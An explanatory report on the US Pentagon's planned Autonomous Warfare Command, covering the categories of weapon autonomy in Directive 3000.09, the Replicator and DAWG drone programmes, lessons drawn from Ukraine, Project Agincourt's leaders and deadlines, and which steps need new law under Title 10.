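# The Autonomous Warfare Command and the US military's push to automate drones and robots

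## What are autonomous weapons and combatant commands?

The Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) is a planned US military headquarters for drones and robots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and his department wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It would bring together the separate drone programmes that the armed services and several other offices now run. The department's legal name is the Department of Defense, but the current administration calls it the Department of War, and most people call it the Pentagon.

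To follow the proposal, a reader needs to know how much of an attack a weapon can carry out without a person, and who buys and who uses weapons in the US military.

### From finding a target to striking it

Military planners call the sequence of steps in a strike the "kill chain". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force has used a six-step version since the late 1990s: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

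A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes. If a crew launches one to look for enemy tanks, finding means spotting a vehicle that may be a tank, fixing means working out its position, and tracking means following it as it moves. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* describes the "target" step as choosing the weapon and the platform that will launch it. In this example, the crew made those choices at launch, so only the decision to attack this particular vehicle remains. Engaging is the dive. Assessing means checking whether the tank is out of action, which someone has to do through another camera because the drone has destroyed itself.

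The same drone could work in four ways, depending on which steps the crew leaves to software.

| Step | Remote control | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator searches the video feed | Operator, or software that flags likely tanks | Software | Software |
| Fix | Operator | Operator or software | Software | Software |
| Track | Operator keeps the camera on the tank | Software | Software | Software |
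| Target | Operator | Operator | Software, while an operator watches | Software |
| Engage | Operator steers the dive | Software steers the dive | Software, unless the operator stops it | Software |
| Assess | Operator, with another camera | Operator, with another camera | Operator, with another camera | Operator afterwards, or another drone's software |

A remotely controlled weapon depends on its radio link, so an enemy who jams the link can end the attack. This is a large part of the military case for autonomy. The Congressional Research Service writes in its *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, that people expect weapons that find and attack targets on their own to be used mainly where communications are poor or blocked.

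### The Pentagon's categories

The Pentagon defines categories of weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon with very advanced tracking software can therefore be in the same category as a fairly old missile.

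A **semi-autonomous weapon system** may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". In the example, the crew marks a tank on the screen and the software flies the drone into it. Some "fire and forget" guided missiles already work like this. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the US company AeroVironment, worked in roughly the same way. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and national security site Just Security, describes how operators flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive. Its guidance system could keep pursuing the chosen target after the data link failed.

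The words "specific target groups" make the semi-autonomous category wider than it first appears. The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, so an operator may select the formation and leave the software to pick a tank within it. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether an operator has selected those tanks in any useful sense, because they might never have been in the formation. The definition does not specify how precisely an operator must describe a group. Under a loose reading, software could do a good deal of the searching for targets in a weapon that still counts as semi-autonomous.

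Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, an **autonomous weapon system** is one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". After a crew launches such a drone, it can attack without any further action from them. The 2012 version of the directive said "human operator". The operator is still a human being in the 2023 version, which, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

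The definition does not require recent forms of artificial intelligence. Just Security considers that it arguably covers Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and attack enemy radars. A radar emits its own signal, which makes it much easier for a machine to recognise than a tank under trees.

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** also selects and attacks targets without waiting for permission, but a person monitors it and can stop the attack. In the example, the crew can see which vehicle the software has picked and can call off the dive until impact. This protection depends on whether the link holds and the crew has time to look, and one person supervising a large swarm will have less time for each drone.

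Sources classify supervised weapons differently. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with autonomous weapons, and Just Security counts them as a separate level. The revised directive's definition of autonomous weapons "includes, but is not limited to" supervised ones, according to the text quoted by DefenseScoop (2023). An official who speaks of an "autonomous weapon" may therefore mean one with or without a supervisor.

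Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, that of the "loop" of decision-making. It matches the Pentagon's categories fairly well:

- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. This is the semi-autonomous category.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and attacks while an operator watches and can intervene. This is the operator-supervised category.
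- With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and attacks without supervision. This is often called full autonomy.

These phrases come from outside the policy. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not require one.

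### What a weapon can do and what its operators let it do

The same drone can move between columns of the table above, although the table treats each way of working as fixed. The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the US defence company Anduril, show how this happens, though the account of them here relies on the Just Security article alone.

Anduril's Lattice software links these drones so that they can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack as a group. Their technical capabilities could plausibly make them autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that after the drone identifies a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. That puts a human in the loop and makes the Altius, as reportedly used, a semi-autonomous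 weapon.

The evidence is a company's three-year-old description of its own product, so it may not describe current practice. But whenever the restriction on a drone lies in settings and operating procedures, a military could lift it without buying a new aircraft, and someone who knows only the drone's specifications cannot tell which category the drone is in.

The same difficulty arises after a strike. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. The drones reportedly pursued supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. An investigator would need to know how the crew had set up the drone that day, and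 the wreckage may not show that.

The definitions also cover only the weapon itself. Software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets to a commander can shape an attack long before anyone launches a drone, but it does not fit easily into any of the categories. To close this gap, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that any software agent that can select and engage targets, including one that directs other weapons, should count as an autonomous weapon system. The rules would then apply wherever the decision is made, but the category would be much wider and would include both munitions and command systems, which fail in different ways. President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive prompted both articles.

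### Who buys weapons and who uses them

Suppose the crew with the loitering munition are American soldiers in South Korea. The Army recruited them, trained them and bought their drone, but it does not direct their operations, because the US military separates preparing forces from using them.

The **military services** (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces. **Combatant commands** are joint headquarters that direct forces from all the services in operations, under the president and the defense secretary. There are eleven, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's procurement blog. Some cover a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command, whose area runs from the waters off California to India's western border. Others cover a function worldwide, such as Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

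The arrangement gives each operation a single commander, whichever services supply the troops. It also means that combatant commanders usually can't buy the drones they need themselves. They can request equipment, but a service normally has to pay for it from the same budget as its own ships, aircraft or tanks.

A **sub-unified command** is a permanent joint command inside a combatant command. The combatant commander creates it, with the defense secretary's approval, for a mission that needs its own commander and staff. Its authority comes from the combatant command. The soldiers in the example would serve under United States Forces Korea, a sub-unified command that reports to Indo-Pacific Command, so the headquarters in Hawaii doesn't have to manage the Korean peninsula itself. In April 2026, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a sub-unified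 command for autonomous warfare, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. By September he was proposing a full combatant command, which ranks higher.

Special Operations Command, which directs units such as the Navy SEALs and the Army's Special Forces, is the important exception to the division of labour. It is a combatant command, but it also has **service-like authorities**, which are powers, normally held by the services, to set requirements, train people and buy equipment. The law gives it its own money to buy equipment, but only equipment specific to special operations. It still relies on the services for much else. For example, the Navy recruits SEALs, and they carry a good deal of equipment that ordinary units also use.

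This combination lets special operations leaders buy some of what they need without first persuading a service. According to Inside Government Contracts, the Pentagon put its drone office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command partly because of these flexible buying powers. Special Operations Command is therefore the closest existing model for what Hegseth proposes, but special operations forces are a small and fairly distinct community, while every service expects to use drones.

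### How the Pentagon normally buys a weapon

A service usually takes a new weapon through five stages. First, it writes a requirement stating what the weapon must do and gets it approved. It then includes the cost in its budget and waits for Congress to provide the money. Next, it holds a competition and signs a contract, which a losing bidder may challenge. Testers then try the weapon under realistic conditions and often send it back for changes. Finally, in the stage called fielding, units receive the weapon along with training and spare parts.

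Much of the delay comes before anyone builds anything. Budget planning starts about two years before the money is available, so a need that emerges after the plans are complete may have to wait for the next round. In November 2025, Hegseth complained that approving requirements documents alone took 300 days, and he abolished the process responsible, according to *Pentagon Transformation*, Wichita Liberty's AI-assisted blog summary of his speech. The figure is Hegseth's own, and he was arguing for the change.

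The stages are meant to stop the services from buying weapons that duplicate one another, cost too much or do not work. A slow decision may be reasonable for a warship that will serve for thirty years, but it is less suitable for a cheap drone, because an enemy may have learned to jam that model before the first units receive it. In a speech covered in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth drew this lesson from Ukraine, where he saw "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

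### The announcement of 30 September 2026

In that speech, at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command as a four-star combatant command with service-like authorities, to be led by a general or admiral of the highest rank now in use. Its purpose is to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the twelfth combatant command, and the summary of the Pentagon's press release in *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) describes it as a functional one. Hegseth also set up Project Agincourt, a team that reports directly to him, to prepare the command by the target date of 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to ask Congress for the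 necessary legislation. The team's leaders have since described the mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", in a memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. That description also covers remotely piloted drones and unarmed robots, so the command's field would be considerably wider than autonomous weapons as Directive 3000.09 defines them.

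## What did the Pentagon try before proposing the command?

The Autonomous Warfare Command is the latest of several attempts since 2023 to get large numbers of drones to American forces. The first was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced on 28 August 2023. She wanted to field "multiple thousands" of drones within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

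### Replicator, 2023 to 2025

Hicks meant Replicator to offset China's advantage in numbers, which she described as "more ships, more missiles, more forces". The programme would buy **attritable** machines, which are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that losing a handful of ships or aircraft can cripple a force that depends on a few expensive ones. A force spread over many cheap machines is harder to find and destroy, and the enemy may have to fire interceptor missiles that cost far more than the drones they bring down.

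The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, ran the programme. The Pentagon chose drone boats and several aircraft, including the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600, and picked seven companies to supply software. In September 2024 it added a second part, for defence against small drones. Hegseth gave that part to a separate task force a year later. The results below are for the first part.

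By the deadline, only hundreds of drones had reached the troops. T.S. Allen, who ran this part of Replicator until early summer 2025, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Another official at the innovation unit said one customer had received "hundreds" of Switchblades. The Army had planned to buy and field more than 1,000 Switchblade 600s in about a year, according to Aviation Today (2025). The exact total is classified, The Washington Times reported on 13 November 2025.

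People involved in the programme still called it a success. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) gives Allen's verdict in its headline, and he said the goal had been on track when he left. Hegseth testified in June 2025 that Replicator had "made enormous strides towards delivering and fielding" thousands of systems, according to Responsible Statecraft. Both men were counting drones that were still on order. Counting orders is a reasonable way to judge whether the Pentagon had learned to sign contracts faster, but Hicks had promised drones in the hands of troops, and Replicator fell well short of that.

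Some of the machines did not work reliably. During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. In a test a few weeks earlier, an accident threw the captain of a support boat into the water. These tests were part of a wider effort to build a fleet of drone vessels, to which Replicator contributed, so they do not measure Replicator alone.

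Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) gives a longer list of faults. The chosen drones had persistent technical problems, connected poorly to the military's existing command systems, and were too expensive and slow to build in the numbers required. Many of the systems officials considered turned out to be unfinished or only concepts. Despite the seven software contracts, Replicator never obtained software that could direct large swarms of different drones.

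Replicator also had no budget line, so officials had to take money from other programmes. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million in the 2023 budget year, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested another $500 million for 2025. Some members of Congress complained that they could not find out what they were paying for. Officials told The Washington Times (2025), for a second article on 18 November, that disputes over control within the Pentagon sometimes slowed the work and that some established contractors thought the innovation unit favoured Silicon Valley start-ups.

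Much of this was predictable. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines", except in rare cases outside the normal budgeting rules. But the Pentagon has released so little about Replicator that outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from faulty machines and how much from slow factories or late funding.

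### Drones without units

Senate Armed Services Committee staff identified a different problem when they briefed reporters on their defence bill in June 2026. "They were buying assets," one said of the Replicator period, but it was unclear how anyone would "force generate" them for combatant commanders, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*.

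Force generation means turning people and equipment into units that a commander can use. If the Pentagon buys 500 loitering munitions for a war in the Pacific, someone has to choose and train the soldiers who will fly them, work out how those soldiers will fight alongside artillery and aircraft, and arrange a supply of batteries and spare parts before Indo-Pacific Command can include the munitions in a war plan. The military services do this routinely for tanks and ships. The innovation unit was a buying office with no troops, so it had to pass the drones to services that had not planned their manpower around them. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern, asking how many people thousands of drones would need and which other units would be left short of people.

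This diagnosis is plausible, but the staffer was speaking anonymously in support of a bill that would permit a new four-star command. It also doesn't explain why deliveries were late, since trained crews would not have sped up production. If it is right, Replicator could have delivered every drone on time and still left commanders with little they could use.

### The move to Special Operations Command

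By September 2025 the Pentagon had handed Replicator to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Its first director was Lt. Gen. Francis Donovan, a Marine who was then deputy head of Special Operations Command. DroneXL (2025) reported that the group had two years to deliver working prototypes, because intelligence assessments gave 2027 as a possible date for Chinese action over Taiwan. In November the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times that the whole Replicator portfolio had moved from the innovation unit to the DAWG, which was part of Special Operations Command.

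The official reason for the move was "rapid procurement and fielding". Inside Government Contracts adds that Special Operations Command has flexible buying powers and is used to moving quickly and working across the services. It also had people to fly the drones, which the innovation unit lacked. In April 2026 the command's leaders told the Senate, in a statement excerpted by Small Wars Journal, that they were the "only Joint Force provider" to the DAWG. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the innovation unit, thought the move "natural". She told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks relayed by the radio station WJBC, that her office had set out to fill gaps and create a more competitive market, and that the next job was to "scale what's scalable".

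Two former defence officials doubted that a new office would help, telling The Washington Times that it might run into the same problems the Replicator team had spent the previous year working through. One hoped its staff would remember that traditional contractors often can't increase production quickly, while companies backed by venture capital can. Special operations forces could test a drone and explain what was wrong with it, but there were too few of them to crew a fleet meant for every service.

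The DAWG took on somewhat different work from Replicator. In December 2025 Adm. Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said it was running computer simulations and holding live exercises well away from the western Pacific. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was focusing on larger one-way attack drones, while the separate Drone Dominance Program bought small ones. Paparo told people who thought Replicator was dead that it was alive, as Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025) reports.

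Donovan's successor, Maj. Gen. Steven Marks, described the group as a go-between. His written testimony to the Senate, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), gave its mission as matching "operational demand with technical innovation and industrial capacity". Operators and engineers work side by side, so complaints from the people flying a drone go straight to the people who can change it. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that was testing companies' software for coordinating many drones at once, which Replicator had lacked. He expected the services to carry out many of the resulting programmes themselves.

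It is hard to tell what the DAWG has delivered. Marks told senators that "this model works" and that it had shortened development times, but he gave no figures for drones or schedules. Pentagon officials had been "largely uncommunicative" about the DAWG's progress, according to DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026), even as they asked Congress to raise its budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

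### What planners took from Ukraine

Both Replicator and the DAWG drew on the war in Ukraine, and American planners' first lesson from it was that they needed drones in large numbers. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate, from a study of the war's second year, that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. This suggests that Ukraine may have been using more drones in a month than Replicator hoped to field in two years. Drone production has grown a great deal since then. In a June 2026 memo, Hegseth put the combined output of America's adversaries at "millions of unmanned systems each year".

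A military can afford such losses only if each drone is cheap. The Drone Dominance Program therefore planned to pay $5,000 each for its first 30,000 drones, or $150 million in total, and $2,300 each by the time it was ordering 150,000, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

Planners also concluded that designs go out of date quickly. Replicator's officials expected to replace each model much sooner than a ship or aircraft. Hegseth went further in September 2026, calling for a system built to adapt, Vincent reported. On this view, a large stockpile of this year's best drone could be a poor purchase, and the Pentagon would do better to pay for factories and engineers that can keep changing the design.

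Marks drew a lesson about organisation from Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own equipment centrally, trains its own operators and develops its own tactics outside conventional doctrine. He said it had used drones to devastating effect against artillery and supply hubs behind the Ukrainian front. He called it "a fundamentally new command structure" and argued that Russia's advantage came from how it organised its drones as well as from having them. Rubicon does combine buying, training and fighting in one unit, which is what the Senate staff found missing from Replicator. But Marks was relying on published reports, and he was defending his own organisation. Rubicon also received a lot of money and fights on a single land front, so its example doesn't show that one headquarters could do the same for a whole military's drones, boats and ground robots.

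The lessons about volume and cost are the hardest to apply to a war with China. In Ukraine, crews can launch small drones from positions close to the enemy. Military experts mostly agree, according to Breaking Defense, that the distances of the Pacific require longer-range, and therefore bigger, drones. Bigger drones generally cost more, so the Pentagon could buy fewer. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether the systems chosen for Replicator could fly far enough to be useful in the region or cope with its weather, and in July 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into these matters. Some observers also worried that drones would take money from munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles, which Indo-Pacific Command also wants.

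Paparo is more optimistic. He argues that cheap drones have made attacking harder everywhere and so favour the defender. Taiwan would not have to conquer China, just as Ukraine does not have to conquer Russia. "In some spaces you need not fight for air or maritime superiority," he said, because denying it to the enemy is enough. A Chinese invasion fleet would have to cross open water, where drone boats and one-way attack drones could strike it.

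His argument depends on having the drones nearby when the attack begins, and Paparo himself spoke of capabilities that can be "quickly deployed in that space". Ukraine can send replacements to the front overland, but the United States would have to store drones and crews near Taiwan in advance or bring them across the Pacific while China tried to stop them. The DAWG's turn towards larger drones partly addresses this problem, but its exercises are secret, so there is little public evidence on whether the approach would work.

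### Two plans in April 2026

Donovan had meanwhile moved to Southern Command (SOUTHCOM), which directs US operations in the Caribbean and in Central and South America. On 21 April 2026 SOUTHCOM (2026) announced that he had ordered the creation of a SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command. Despite the similar name, it is much smaller than the command Hegseth proposed in September. It is meant to use drones in one region, to fight drug-trafficking networks and respond to natural disasters.

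The US military was already conducting deadly strikes there on boats it alleges were carrying drugs. DefenseScoop expected the new command's drones to support strikes, patrols and humanitarian work. At the time of the announcement, Southern Command still had to work out with the DAWG and the services which people and equipment were available. A spokesperson described a "deliberate and phased approach" and did not say when the command would be fully operational.

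Eight days later, Hegseth testified to the House that a sub-unified command was coming, but it was unclear whether he meant Donovan's command or another one. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official, when asked, referred the reporter back to the testimony. Inside Government Contracts said Hegseth more likely meant a new body under Special Operations Command that would put what the DAWG developed to use in operations, because a command for one region seemed too small to match the Pentagon's budget request.

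The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the sub-unified command. In June, the Senate committee approved a bill that would permit a full four-star combatant command for drones and robots, and reporters were asking how it would fit with Southern Command's group, according to Defense One (2026). By the end of September, Hegseth was proposing a four-star command himself.

He may have had a full combatant command in mind all along. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article from the spring, cites internal documents that showed an intention to turn the DAWG into one. The article misstates Replicator's goal, so this is weak evidence. As Vincent notes, the change means the Pentagon now needs legislation, which a sub-unified command would not have required.

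### Where the DAWG stands now

The DAWG still exists but has a new superior. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth signed a memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which created a single post to oversee most of the Pentagon's drone programmes. The portfolio manager reports to the deputy defense secretary and oversees smaller aircraft, most drone boats, ground robots, swarming software and defences against drones, but not the largest existing weapons programmes.

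The portfolio manager, a Pentagon official, now directs the DAWG's missions and money, but the DAWG's staff stay where they were in the organisation and can remain within Special Operations Command. In July a spokesperson declined to say whether anyone was filling the new post, even temporarily, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. In August the Navy appointed its own portfolio manager to work alongside the new office, and blamed slow deliveries on "years of fragmented requirements, resourcing, and acquisition practices", according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

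The June memo largely centralised how the Pentagon buys drones, but it did much less to address the problem the Senate staff had described. Hegseth specified that the manager's power to assign people and organisations to drone work "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", so buying drones and using them in combat remained under separate leadership. In his September speech, he promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" under the new command and said that each military department would begin to create career paths for drone and robot specialists. It is not yet clear whether the DAWG will become part of that command.

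## What would the Autonomous Warfare Command do, and is a separate command needed?

Hegseth has not made clear how much control the new four-star commander would have over drone buying or combat operations, and much of the argument about the command depends on that.

### The speech and the memorandum

Hegseth spoke at Quantico to junior officers and enlisted leaders, whose units would fly many of the drones. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes him as telling them, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The same day, the Pentagon released a memorandum on Project Agincourt and its path to the new command. *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare* (Chastain, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, quotes the memorandum's description of a command that would "lead the Joint Force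 in unmanned and autonomous warfare".

"Lead" could mean several things. Suppose the Army bases a unit of long-range attack drones in Japan. The new commander might choose the drones, train the crews and then hand the unit to Indo-Pacific Command, which would decide when to launch. One officer would then still direct the defence of the region. Or the new commander might keep the unit and give the launch orders as well. Two four-star officers would then have forces in the same battle, which combatant commands exist largely to prevent.

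The mission the Pentagon has since approved seems closer to the first arrangement. In their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, the leaders of Project Agincourt focus mainly on building and sustaining drones with industry. They also want the command to "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on stopping drones than the United States spends on sending them. That wording would allow the command either to supply combat power to others or to use it itself.

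Hegseth was more specific about buying. He wants "warfighting acquisition, not just acquisition that happens at the Pentagon", with decisions and money closer to frontline units, Vincent reported. For example, a crew whose drones keep losing their radio link might work with an engineer on the spot, use a local budget to buy a different radio and try it the following week. If the radio worked, the command could order it for everyone. A single crew can't do that, and it is the step that most obviously needs a large headquarters.

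He gave no settled budget for any of this. Inside Government Contracts calculates that the Pentagon had asked for about $74 billion for drones and drone defences in the 2027 budget year, but that sum covers the whole department. The command's start-up money would come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

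### Careers and component commands

The plan would also change the services, since the career paths that Hegseth promised depend on new occupational specialties for drones and robots. An occupational specialty is the job category under which a service trains, assigns and promotes someone. Without a drone specialty, an infantry sergeant who becomes very good at flying attack drones may return to an ordinary rifle company at the next posting, and a promotion board may give little credit for the time spent on drones. A specialty would let the sergeant keep working with drones, teach others and be promoted for that work.

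In October, Hegseth and the civilian heads of the military departments discussed the plan at the annual convention of the Association of the United States Army. Hegseth said each service would also create a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A component command consists of the forces that one service contributes to a combatant command, led by an officer of that service. The Pacific Fleet, for example, is the Navy's component of Indo-Pacific Command. Most of the people in the new command would therefore still belong to a service, which would pay them and manage their careers.

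The Army moved first. A memo of 1 October ordered its vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). This may become the Army's component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, although "futures" suggests a broader job than drones. The Army has recently reorganised this kind of work, opening an Army Futures Command in 2018 to modernise its equipment and merging it with its training command in 2025.

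In the same speech, Hegseth announced plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent, Xinhua reported. A new four-star headquarters with several component commands needs quite a few of them, so the services would have to give up senior posts elsewhere both to meet the cut and to staff the new command.

### Project Agincourt and its leaders

Hegseth named the preparatory team after the 1415 Battle of Agincourt, in which, he said, an outnumbered English army with longbows beat a French force in "legacy armor". Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The comparison is better than this suggests, though perhaps for a reason Hegseth did not intend. A longbow was cheap, but an archer needed years of practice to use one well, and England could field thousands of archers because it had spent generations training them.

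Owen West, the project's chief executive, is a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to do the job. From 2017 to 2019 he was the assistant secretary of defense overseeing special operations, the nearest existing model for the command.

Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer, is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer, an enlisted rank well below the officers who usually design a combatant command. He led the development of drone boats, aircraft and containerised systems at the Naval Special Warfare Development Group, better known as SEAL Team Six. He was the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*. Hegseth asked West to focus on risk, resources and scale, and Strasiser to focus on what happens when crews use the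 machines in combat.

The same summary of the Pentagon's release reports that Hegseth also put West and Strasiser in charge of the portfolio office he had created in June, and told that office to lead Project Agincourt. The office was meant to report to Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg, according to Breaking Defense (2026), but the two men report directly to Hegseth. They now run most drone buying while they design the headquarters that might take it over. This should make the handover easier, but it also means that the people deciding how much power the command needs already hold a good part of it.

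In October the leaders published an open letter to the armed forces and industry. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (*Newsroom America*, 2026) quotes one line from it, "urgency does not excuse imprecision". The article also reports that the leaders want to be judged on how fast troops receive a solution to an operational problem, in a form that industry can produce in quantity, and not on paperwork milestones.

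One advantage of this measure is that Replicator would have done badly on it, because a drone on order doesn't yet solve anyone's problem. But someone still has to decide when to start timing, which problems to include and whether the solution worked. A headquarters that picks easy problems, or stops timing on the day of delivery, could report excellent times while crews struggle with faulty equipment. An outside tester would have to check whether the solution worked, which would make the measure much more useful.

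### The deadlines

West and Strasiser set dates for these ambitions in the 30 November memo to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the directors of defence agencies.

| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics career fields |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and service-like authorities |
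| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump the Pentagon's choice for the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Vincent published the memo two days before the first deadline and did not report whether the Pentagon would meet it. The guidance would be an internal document, so the Pentagon could have sent it on time without announcing it. The clearest public evidence that it was sent would be orders from the Army, Navy and Air Force creating the new career fields. Hegseth said in September that the Pentagon was phasing these in "today", but two months later his team was still setting a date for directing the services to act.

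Initial operational capability is a modest standard, normally meaning that an organisation can do some of its work, with full capability to follow later. If AUTOWARCOM has a commander, a few hundred staff and control of some programmes in October 2027, the Pentagon could fairly say it had met its target. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) reviewed seven of Hegseth's recent initiatives for CSIS and expects a long process for all of them, both those with support from both parties and those facing opposition.

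Congress usually passes the NDAA, the main law it uses to change the Pentagon's legal powers, in December. If West and Strasiser wait until the second deadline, at the end of December 2026, to discuss their proposals with members, those proposals could easily miss that year's law. The next NDAA would probably not pass until about December 2027, two months after the command is due to begin operating.

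They seem to have allowed for this, writing that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". How much of the plan could go ahead this way depends on Title 10 of the US Code, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

### Which steps need a new law

Under section 161 of Title 10, the president establishes combatant commands and decides what forces they have, acting through the defense secretary and with the advice of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A new unified combatant command therefore doesn't need its own statute, although Vincent reported in December that it requires statutory authorisation. In peacetime the president must notify Congress within 60 days of creating one. George W. Bush used this power to create Africa Command in 2007, and Donald Trump used it for Space Command, which opened in 2019. Congress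 can still attach conditions or refuse the money in a yearly law.

New legislation matters for the other half of Hegseth's announcement, the service-like authorities. The table separates the steps.

| Step | Who can take it | Main provision in Title 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Create the headquarters and give it a mission | The president, who then notifies Congress | Section 161 |
| Install a four-star commander | The president nominates; the Senate confirms | Section 601 |
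| Move existing units under the commander | The defense secretary directs the services to assign them | Section 162 |
| Create career fields | The services, on the secretary's order | Sections 7013, 8013 and 9013 |
| Let the commander sign contracts | The secretary, by delegating his own powers | Section 113 |
| Give the command lasting buying powers and a separate budget | Congress | Section 167 is the model |
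| Provide new money | Congress | Yearly and special spending laws |

So Trump could create the command immediately, but the Senate would have to confirm its permanent commander, which gives senators some bargaining power even if the Pentagon asks them for nothing else.

Section 113 lets the secretary exercise his powers through almost anyone in the department unless a law forbids it, so he could let the new commander award contracts, run competitions and approve requirements for drones. There is some precedent for this. Transportation Command, a combatant command with nothing like a service's powers, already contracts with commercial airlines and shipping companies to carry military cargo.

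The command would face legal limits if it tried to take work away from the services. Federal law makes the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force responsible for recruiting, training and equipping their forces. Section 125 generally stops the defense secretary from substantially transferring a function that a law has assigned to someone else. It lets him reassign the development and use of new weapons, but only among the military departments and the armed forces, and a combatant command is neither. He can order the Navy to consult the new commander about drone boats, but he probably could not transfer the Navy's whole responsibility for equipping sailors with them to the command.

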